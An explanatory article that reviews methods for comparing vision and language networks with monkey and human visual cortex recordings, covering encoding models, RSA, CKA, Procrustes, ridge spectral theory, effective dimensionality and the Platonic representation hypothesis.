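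One study compared how well three kinds of network predict the visual responses of four people and six macaques to the same 1,000 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). Thirteen networks had learned from images alone, ten (including versions of CLIP) from images with text, and sixteen from text alone. The researchers gave the sixteen language models five captions for each photograph instead of the photograph itself, then averaged the embeddings.

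The human recordings were fMRI. The monkey recordings were multi-unit activity in the first 150 ms after a photograph appeared. They came from 394 sites in the IT of five monkeys and 34 sites in the V1 of the sixth. For each voxel or site, the team fitted a ridge encoding model to 500 of the photographs and correlated its predictions with the responses to the other 500. The table gives the average correlations for each network's best layer.

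| | Vision only | Vision with language | Language only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque IT | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque V1 (one monkey) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

The language models predicted responses in human high-level visual cortex almost as well as the vision networks, and they also predicted responses in monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They did much worse in early visual cortex, so the mapping isn't flexible enough to fit any neural response. Training vision networks with captions didn't clearly improve their predictions in either species. Language models that predicted the human brain better also tended to predict the monkey brain better, with a rank correlation of 0.64.

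Conwell and colleagues argue that if language models also predict monkey IT, their success at predicting human brain activity is not evidence that language has reshaped human vision. They call this argument the "monkey razor". They propose a simpler explanation, that language reflects the statistical structure of the visual world. Captions mention the objects and scenes in a photograph, so photographs with similar captions tend to share the visual features that drive IT.

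The choice of photographs probably improves the fit. NSD contains only about 40 kinds of scene, and a model given only the kind of scene could predict part of an IT site's response. Such a baseline would show how much of the 0.338 requires a language model.

There is solid evidence that caption embeddings predict responses in human visual cortex, but similar findings in monkeys make language a poor explanation for this. Semantic predictions of this kind go back to *Visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models* (2022), which mapped 512-number caption embeddings to fMRI responses and predicted them well along the ventral stream and beyond. In a press release on AlphaGalileo about the published version, Adrien Doerig said that "human visual representations mirror how modern language models represent meaning". *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models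 of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) found that machine-written captions also work, with significant predictions in at least 90% of the voxels in high-level visual areas.

### What monkeys and people don't share

Language could still have a smaller effect on the human visual system. To test this, Conwell and colleagues predicted human high-level cortex from macaque IT, the best vision network and the best language model, separately and in every combination. Of the variance that all three explained together, 67% was shared between macaque IT and at least one of the networks. The vision network uniquely explained 18.4% and the language model 14.6%. If language explained the difference between the species, the language model should have uniquely explained more than the vision network.

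This argument depends on how well the 394 recording sites represent IT, because anything the electrodes missed counts as uniquely human. When the team predicted macaque IT using tens of thousands of human voxels as one of the three predictors, the language model added almost nothing to the other two. Captions may capture something that only the human brain represents, or the many voxels may have left less for the language model to add.

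Coverage and noise strongly affect these comparisons. In an earlier version of *Is visual cortex really “language-aligned”?*, Conwell, MacMahon and colleagues (2024) predicted human high-level cortex from macaque IT with an average correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.332 for the language models. The embeddings contain no measurement noise and provide thousands of features, while the macaque recordings are noisy and come from a few hundred sites, so the difference does not show that a language model resembles human visual cortex more closely than monkey visual cortex does.

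In two monkeys, the prediction scores of vision and language models rose and fell almost in parallel over half a second. This counts against the idea that language models predict only a late, conceptual part of the response. However, the team used 150 ms windows, which would hide a short delay.

*Language modulates vision* (2025) argues that language affects visual processing. It compares CLIP with two vision networks of the same architecture, one trained on category labels and one on images alone, and also uses data from people with brain lesions. The monkey razor weakens the model comparison more than the lesion evidence, because lesions can show whether visual responses change when damage disrupts the language system.

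### Containment in one direction

The scores above come from encoding models, whereas a decoder's success shows that the activity linearly contains the latent. Suppose neural activity carries two independent features of equal variance, $a$ and $b$, and the latent consists of $a$ alone. A decoder recovers the latent perfectly, but an encoding model based on the latent explains only half of the activity's variance, because the latent has no information about $b$.

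Predicting CLIP embeddings from spikes shows that the spikes carry some of the information in CLIP, but not that CLIP captures what the spikes encode. Conversely, a network with thousands of features may represent everything a small group of neurons encodes and much that they don't.

*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) fits ridge regressions in both directions. It averages the explained variance over neurons to get $R_{fwd}$ and over network units to get $R_{rev}$, then combines them:

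$$BPI = \frac{2R_{fwd}R_{rev}}{R_{fwd}+R_{rev}} .$$

This index is low if either score is low. With a forward score of 0.6 and a reverse score of 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.4 but the index is 0.3. However, the reverse score may be low only because the electrodes missed the neurons that match the remaining units.

Comparisons between two animals of the same species provide a natural standard for comparing a model with a brain. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) recommends fitting maps in both directions, as one would between two animals. According to the paper, matching single units one-to-one is too strict because individual animals differ, while linear maps may be too flexible to tell one neural mechanism from another.

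### Stretching one axis

Even when model latents and neural activity linearly predict each other perfectly, the distances between images can differ between the two spaces. Suppose images A, B and C have the latents (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1). A's nearest neighbour is C, at a distance of 1. If the neural space is the same except that the second axis is stretched tenfold, C is at (0, 10) and A's nearest neighbour is B.

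If a neuron's firing rate is $2f_1 + 5f_2$ in the original coordinates, it is $2g_1 + 0.5g_2$ in the stretched ones, where $g_1 = f_1$ and $g_2 = 10f_2$. The two formulas give the same rate for every image, so unpenalised regression is equally accurate in both spaces, provided there are more training images than latent dimensions. Changing the basis doesn't affect its accuracy either. Retrieval scores can change with the stretch because they depend on distances.

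Three common measures compare the geometry more strictly. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the distances between all pairs of images in one system with those in the other. Procrustes analysis rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures how far apart they remain. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products between images. In its linear form,

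$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F} ,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ hold the two systems' responses to the same images, with the mean of each column removed. The last column of the table compares the original latents with the stretched ones for the three images. A perfect match scores 1.

| Measure | What it ignores | Original against stretched |
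| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpenalised regression | Any rotation, mixing or stretching of the latents | 1 |
| RSA (correlated distances) | Rotation, overall scale, a constant added to all distances | −0.39 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, overall scale; largely also directions with little variance | 0.43 |
| Procrustes (scaled to equal size) | Rotation, overall scale | 0.71 |

The measures disagree about how bad the mismatch is, which makes a score hard to interpret on its own.

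CKA can also badly mislead an experimenter who cares about a low-variance variable, because it can stay close to 1 when a model leaves that variable out. Suppose that neural activity carries two independent variables, one with nine times the variance of the other. A model that copies only the higher-variance variable has a CKA of 0.99. Its Procrustes score is 0.95, which corresponds to an angle of 18°, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° is no match.

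In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cueva and co-workers (2024) adjusted artificial datasets step by step to make them more similar to neural recordings from five experiments on monkeys. Regression and CKA could give high scores to datasets that did not encode the variables the monkeys needed for their task, while Procrustes distance behaved differently.

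### How the spread of variance affects a ridge score

Unlike unpenalised regression, ridge regression is sensitive to stretching. In the stretched-axis example, the weight on the second feature falls from 5 to 0.5, so its penalty falls from 25 to 0.25. Ridge scores therefore depend partly on how a network spreads its variance over its dimensions.

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, split the error of an encoding model accordingly. They describe a network by its principal directions, the directions found by PCA. In slightly changed notation, the unexplained share of the neural response is

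$$E = \sum_i W_i E_i , \qquad E_i = \frac{\kappa^2}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{1}{(p\,v_i+\kappa)^2} .$$

Here $v_i$ is the network's variance along direction $i$, $W_i$ is the share of the neural response that lies along it, and $p$ is the number of training images. $W_i$ measures alignment between network and brain. $E_i$ depends only on the network's variances, the number of images and the penalty $\lambda$, through

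$$\kappa = \lambda + \kappa\sum_i \frac{v_i}{p\,v_i+\kappa} , \qquad \gamma = \sum_i \frac{p\,v_i^2}{(p\,v_i+\kappa)^2} .$$

The number $\kappa$ acts as an effective penalty. If the network has more dimensions than there are training images, $\kappa$ stays above zero even without a ridge penalty, so stretching an axis can change the score of unpenalised regression too.

Suppose there are ten training images, a penalty of 1, and two networks with the same two features. Both features have a variance of 1 in the first network, while in the second their variances are 1.9 and 0.1. If a neuron depends equally on both features, the formula gives an error of 1.4% for the first network and 16% for the second. If the neuron depends only on the first feature, the errors are 1.4% and 0.4%. Networks that carry the same information can therefore score differently, depending on how much variance they give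 the features the neuron depends on. The comparison of GAN and CLIP latents on Dado and colleagues' monkey may partly reflect such differences in variance.

Canatar and colleagues tested the theory by using 516 stages of 32 vision networks to predict responses in V1, V2, V4 and IT. For V4 and IT, the predicted errors matched the measured ones almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.97). Networks with the same total error could differ in how that error was distributed. For example, one might miss 40% of the response along a single direction, while another might miss 10% along each of four.

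The ranking of networks can also depend on the number of training images. Low-variance directions contribute almost nothing to the prediction when there are few images, but they contribute more as images are added, so a network with useful information in those directions can move up the ranking.

### Does high dimensionality raise scores by itself?

A common summary of how evenly a network spreads its variance is its effective dimensionality,

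$$ED = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2} .$$

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5.

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, computed the effective dimensionality of 568 layers of convolutional networks. Layers with higher effective dimensionality better predicted the responses of 168 recording sites in macaque IT. The relationship held among layers at the same depth, and even among untrained networks. It also appeared with RSA, which involves no fitting, so the relationship can't be only a side effect of regression. The high-dimensional networks were also better at learning new object categories, which Elmoznino and Bonner take as a sign that rich representations are useful for vision.

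Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) interpret the same kind of relationship less favourably in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. Their concern began with grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. They had trained more than 11,000 networks to track position. Most learned the task, but almost none developed grid-like units unless the researchers chose a training target that built them in. An earlier study had nevertheless concluded from good regression scores that such networks were excellent models of the brain area that contains grid cells.

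In *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* (2024), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues argue that regression scores have stopped being a useful measure because the field optimises them, an example of Goodhart's law. They suggest that a network with more dimensions gives the regression more varied features, some combination of which will fit the data. In support, they cite three groups' results, for mouse grid-cell cortex, macaque IT and human auditory cortex, in which the score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the effective dimensionality.

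Other teams did not find this relationship. Canatar and colleagues report that effective dimensionality was not well correlated with prediction error in their data, and an early version of *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, by Conwell and others, found no link across a varied set of trained networks. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that architecture itself affects effective dimensionality, so comparisons should include only similar networks. They also average each feature over the image before computing effective dimensionality, which Conwell's team did not. Both points would also apply to Canatar and colleagues, who mixed architectures and used the full activations.

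The most useful evidence on whether dimensionality is enough comes from a calculation by Canatar and colleagues. They combined the variances of a trained network with the alignment of an untrained one, and vice versa. For IT, the trained network's alignment greatly lowered the error with either set of variances. Its variances made little difference, although the untrained network's variance was concentrated in far fewer directions. They tested this on one architecture, but the result suggests that training improves the fit by changing which features the network represents, as well as how many.

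Elmoznino and Bonner acknowledge that, under their theory, high-dimensional networks should explain neural activity better even if the brain's code is low-dimensional. A high score for such a network is therefore not evidence that the brain's code is high-dimensional.

### Tests on known networks

One can test the method by replacing the brain with a network whose design is known. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, did this with six architectures, including convolutional networks, a recurrent network and a transformer. They treated one as the "brain" and used regression to test which of the six best predicted 3,000 of its units. The correct candidate had the same architecture and training data as the "brain" but, in nearly all cases, different random initial weights.

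Ridge regression picked the right architecture for most layers, but a wrong one for several layers of three networks. It matched some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, most closely to CORnet-S, a recurrent network. A neuroscientist who got the same result from an area of a real brain might have concluded that the area relies on recurrence. CKA gave the right architecture the highest score in every case tested, though some wrong ones came close.

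These conditions were favorable, with no noise and the target's exact architecture among the candidates. When Han and colleagues left out that architecture and asked only whether the target used convolution or attention, they found no significant difference for many layers. Images of textures and noise distinguished the networks less well than more realistic images did, even for early layers.

Brain-Score is a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict visual cortex. Very different architectures get nearly the same IT score on it, with a standard deviation of 0.016 in Han and colleagues' sample. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) shows that such differences may mean little. Changing the weights of the top-ranked model while holding its input–output function fixed moved its IT score from 0.618 to 0.719. Part of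 that range came from tailoring the changes to particular sites and images, but on new sites and images the range was still 0.039, more than twice the standard deviation across architectures.

Even with more data, a flexible linear fit may not identify the right network. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) used known networks to simulate human choices, then tried to recover which network had produced them using flexible linear fits. Accuracy stayed below 80% even with millions of simulated trials, mainly because the fitted linear map changed the networks' geometry.

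New experiments may distinguish between networks that regression can't tell apart. In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report that networks that predict neural responses accurately differ greatly in how well the images they generate control real neurons. Han and colleagues recommend designing images for which the candidate networks make different predictions.

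### Evidence that brains and networks converge

The similarity could still be real despite these problems. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) quotes as the idea that networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". On this view, networks trained on different data for different purposes become more alike as they improve because they all model the same world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends this reasoning to brains. If a brain also models that world, larger and better-trained networks should resemble it more.

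Conwell and colleagues consider their monkey results consistent with the hypothesis. They add that vision and language networks might have similar representations because their training data from the internet overlap, which would be a much less interesting explanation.

Some of the best evidence for shared geometry comes from studying which dimensions networks share. Elmoznino and Bonner note that networks with different random starting points end up with similar high-variance components but different low-variance ones. Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner measured how widely each dimension recurs across many vision networks, and found that the dimensions most networks shared also most resembled human visual cortex. Flexible regression can't easily explain this, because flexibility alone wouldn't favour shared dimensions over a network's idiosyncratic ones. The shared dimensions may still be coarse,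 such as whether a picture contains an animal.

Evidence that doesn't rely on a general linear map is also growing. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) learned a separate embedding of each person's fMRI responses, then translated between people using only rotations, which it learned without pairing responses to the same image. Rotations preserve all distances, so this success is much stronger evidence of shared geometry than a linear fit would be. However, the result concerns geometry shared between people, not between people and networks. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025) found that people's similarity judgements of images and of their captions share a common geometry, and that both predict activity in human visual cortex.

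The clearest challenge comes from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which shows that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. For unrelated random data with $n$ images and equal variance in all $d$ dimensions, linear CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 images, that gives 0.09 for 100 dimensions and 0.5 for 1,000 dimensions. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers often report only the best-matching pair of layers, which raises the expected score further. Conwell and colleagues reduced this selection effect by choosing each network's best layer on the training images.

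Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling which image goes with which response and recomputing the whole score, including the search over layers. They count a real score only as far as it exceeds the shuffled ones. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence between vision and language networks disappeared on global measures such as CKA. Agreement about neighbours survived, measured by the share of an image's $k$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. Chance for this measure is $k/(n-1)$, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 images, regardless of the networks' width. The exact distances to the neighbours did not agree. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, uses the same result to support a warning that accepting the hypothesis may mean mistaking spurious correlation for representation.

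A linear fit between spikes and latents can't test even this weaker form of convergence, because stretching one axis of the latent space can change an image's neighbours without changing the fit. One could instead compare each image's neighbours in the neural responses with its neighbours in the latent space. Noise would change the neural neighbours, so the natural ceiling is the agreement between two halves of the repeated showings, or between two monkeys. Shuffling the images within each category would show whether the agreement reflects more than shared categories.

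*The Platonic Brain* (2026) adds a condition for interpreting growing similarity between networks and EEG recordings as convergence. Independently trained models of EEG should first become more similar to one another as they grow and improve.
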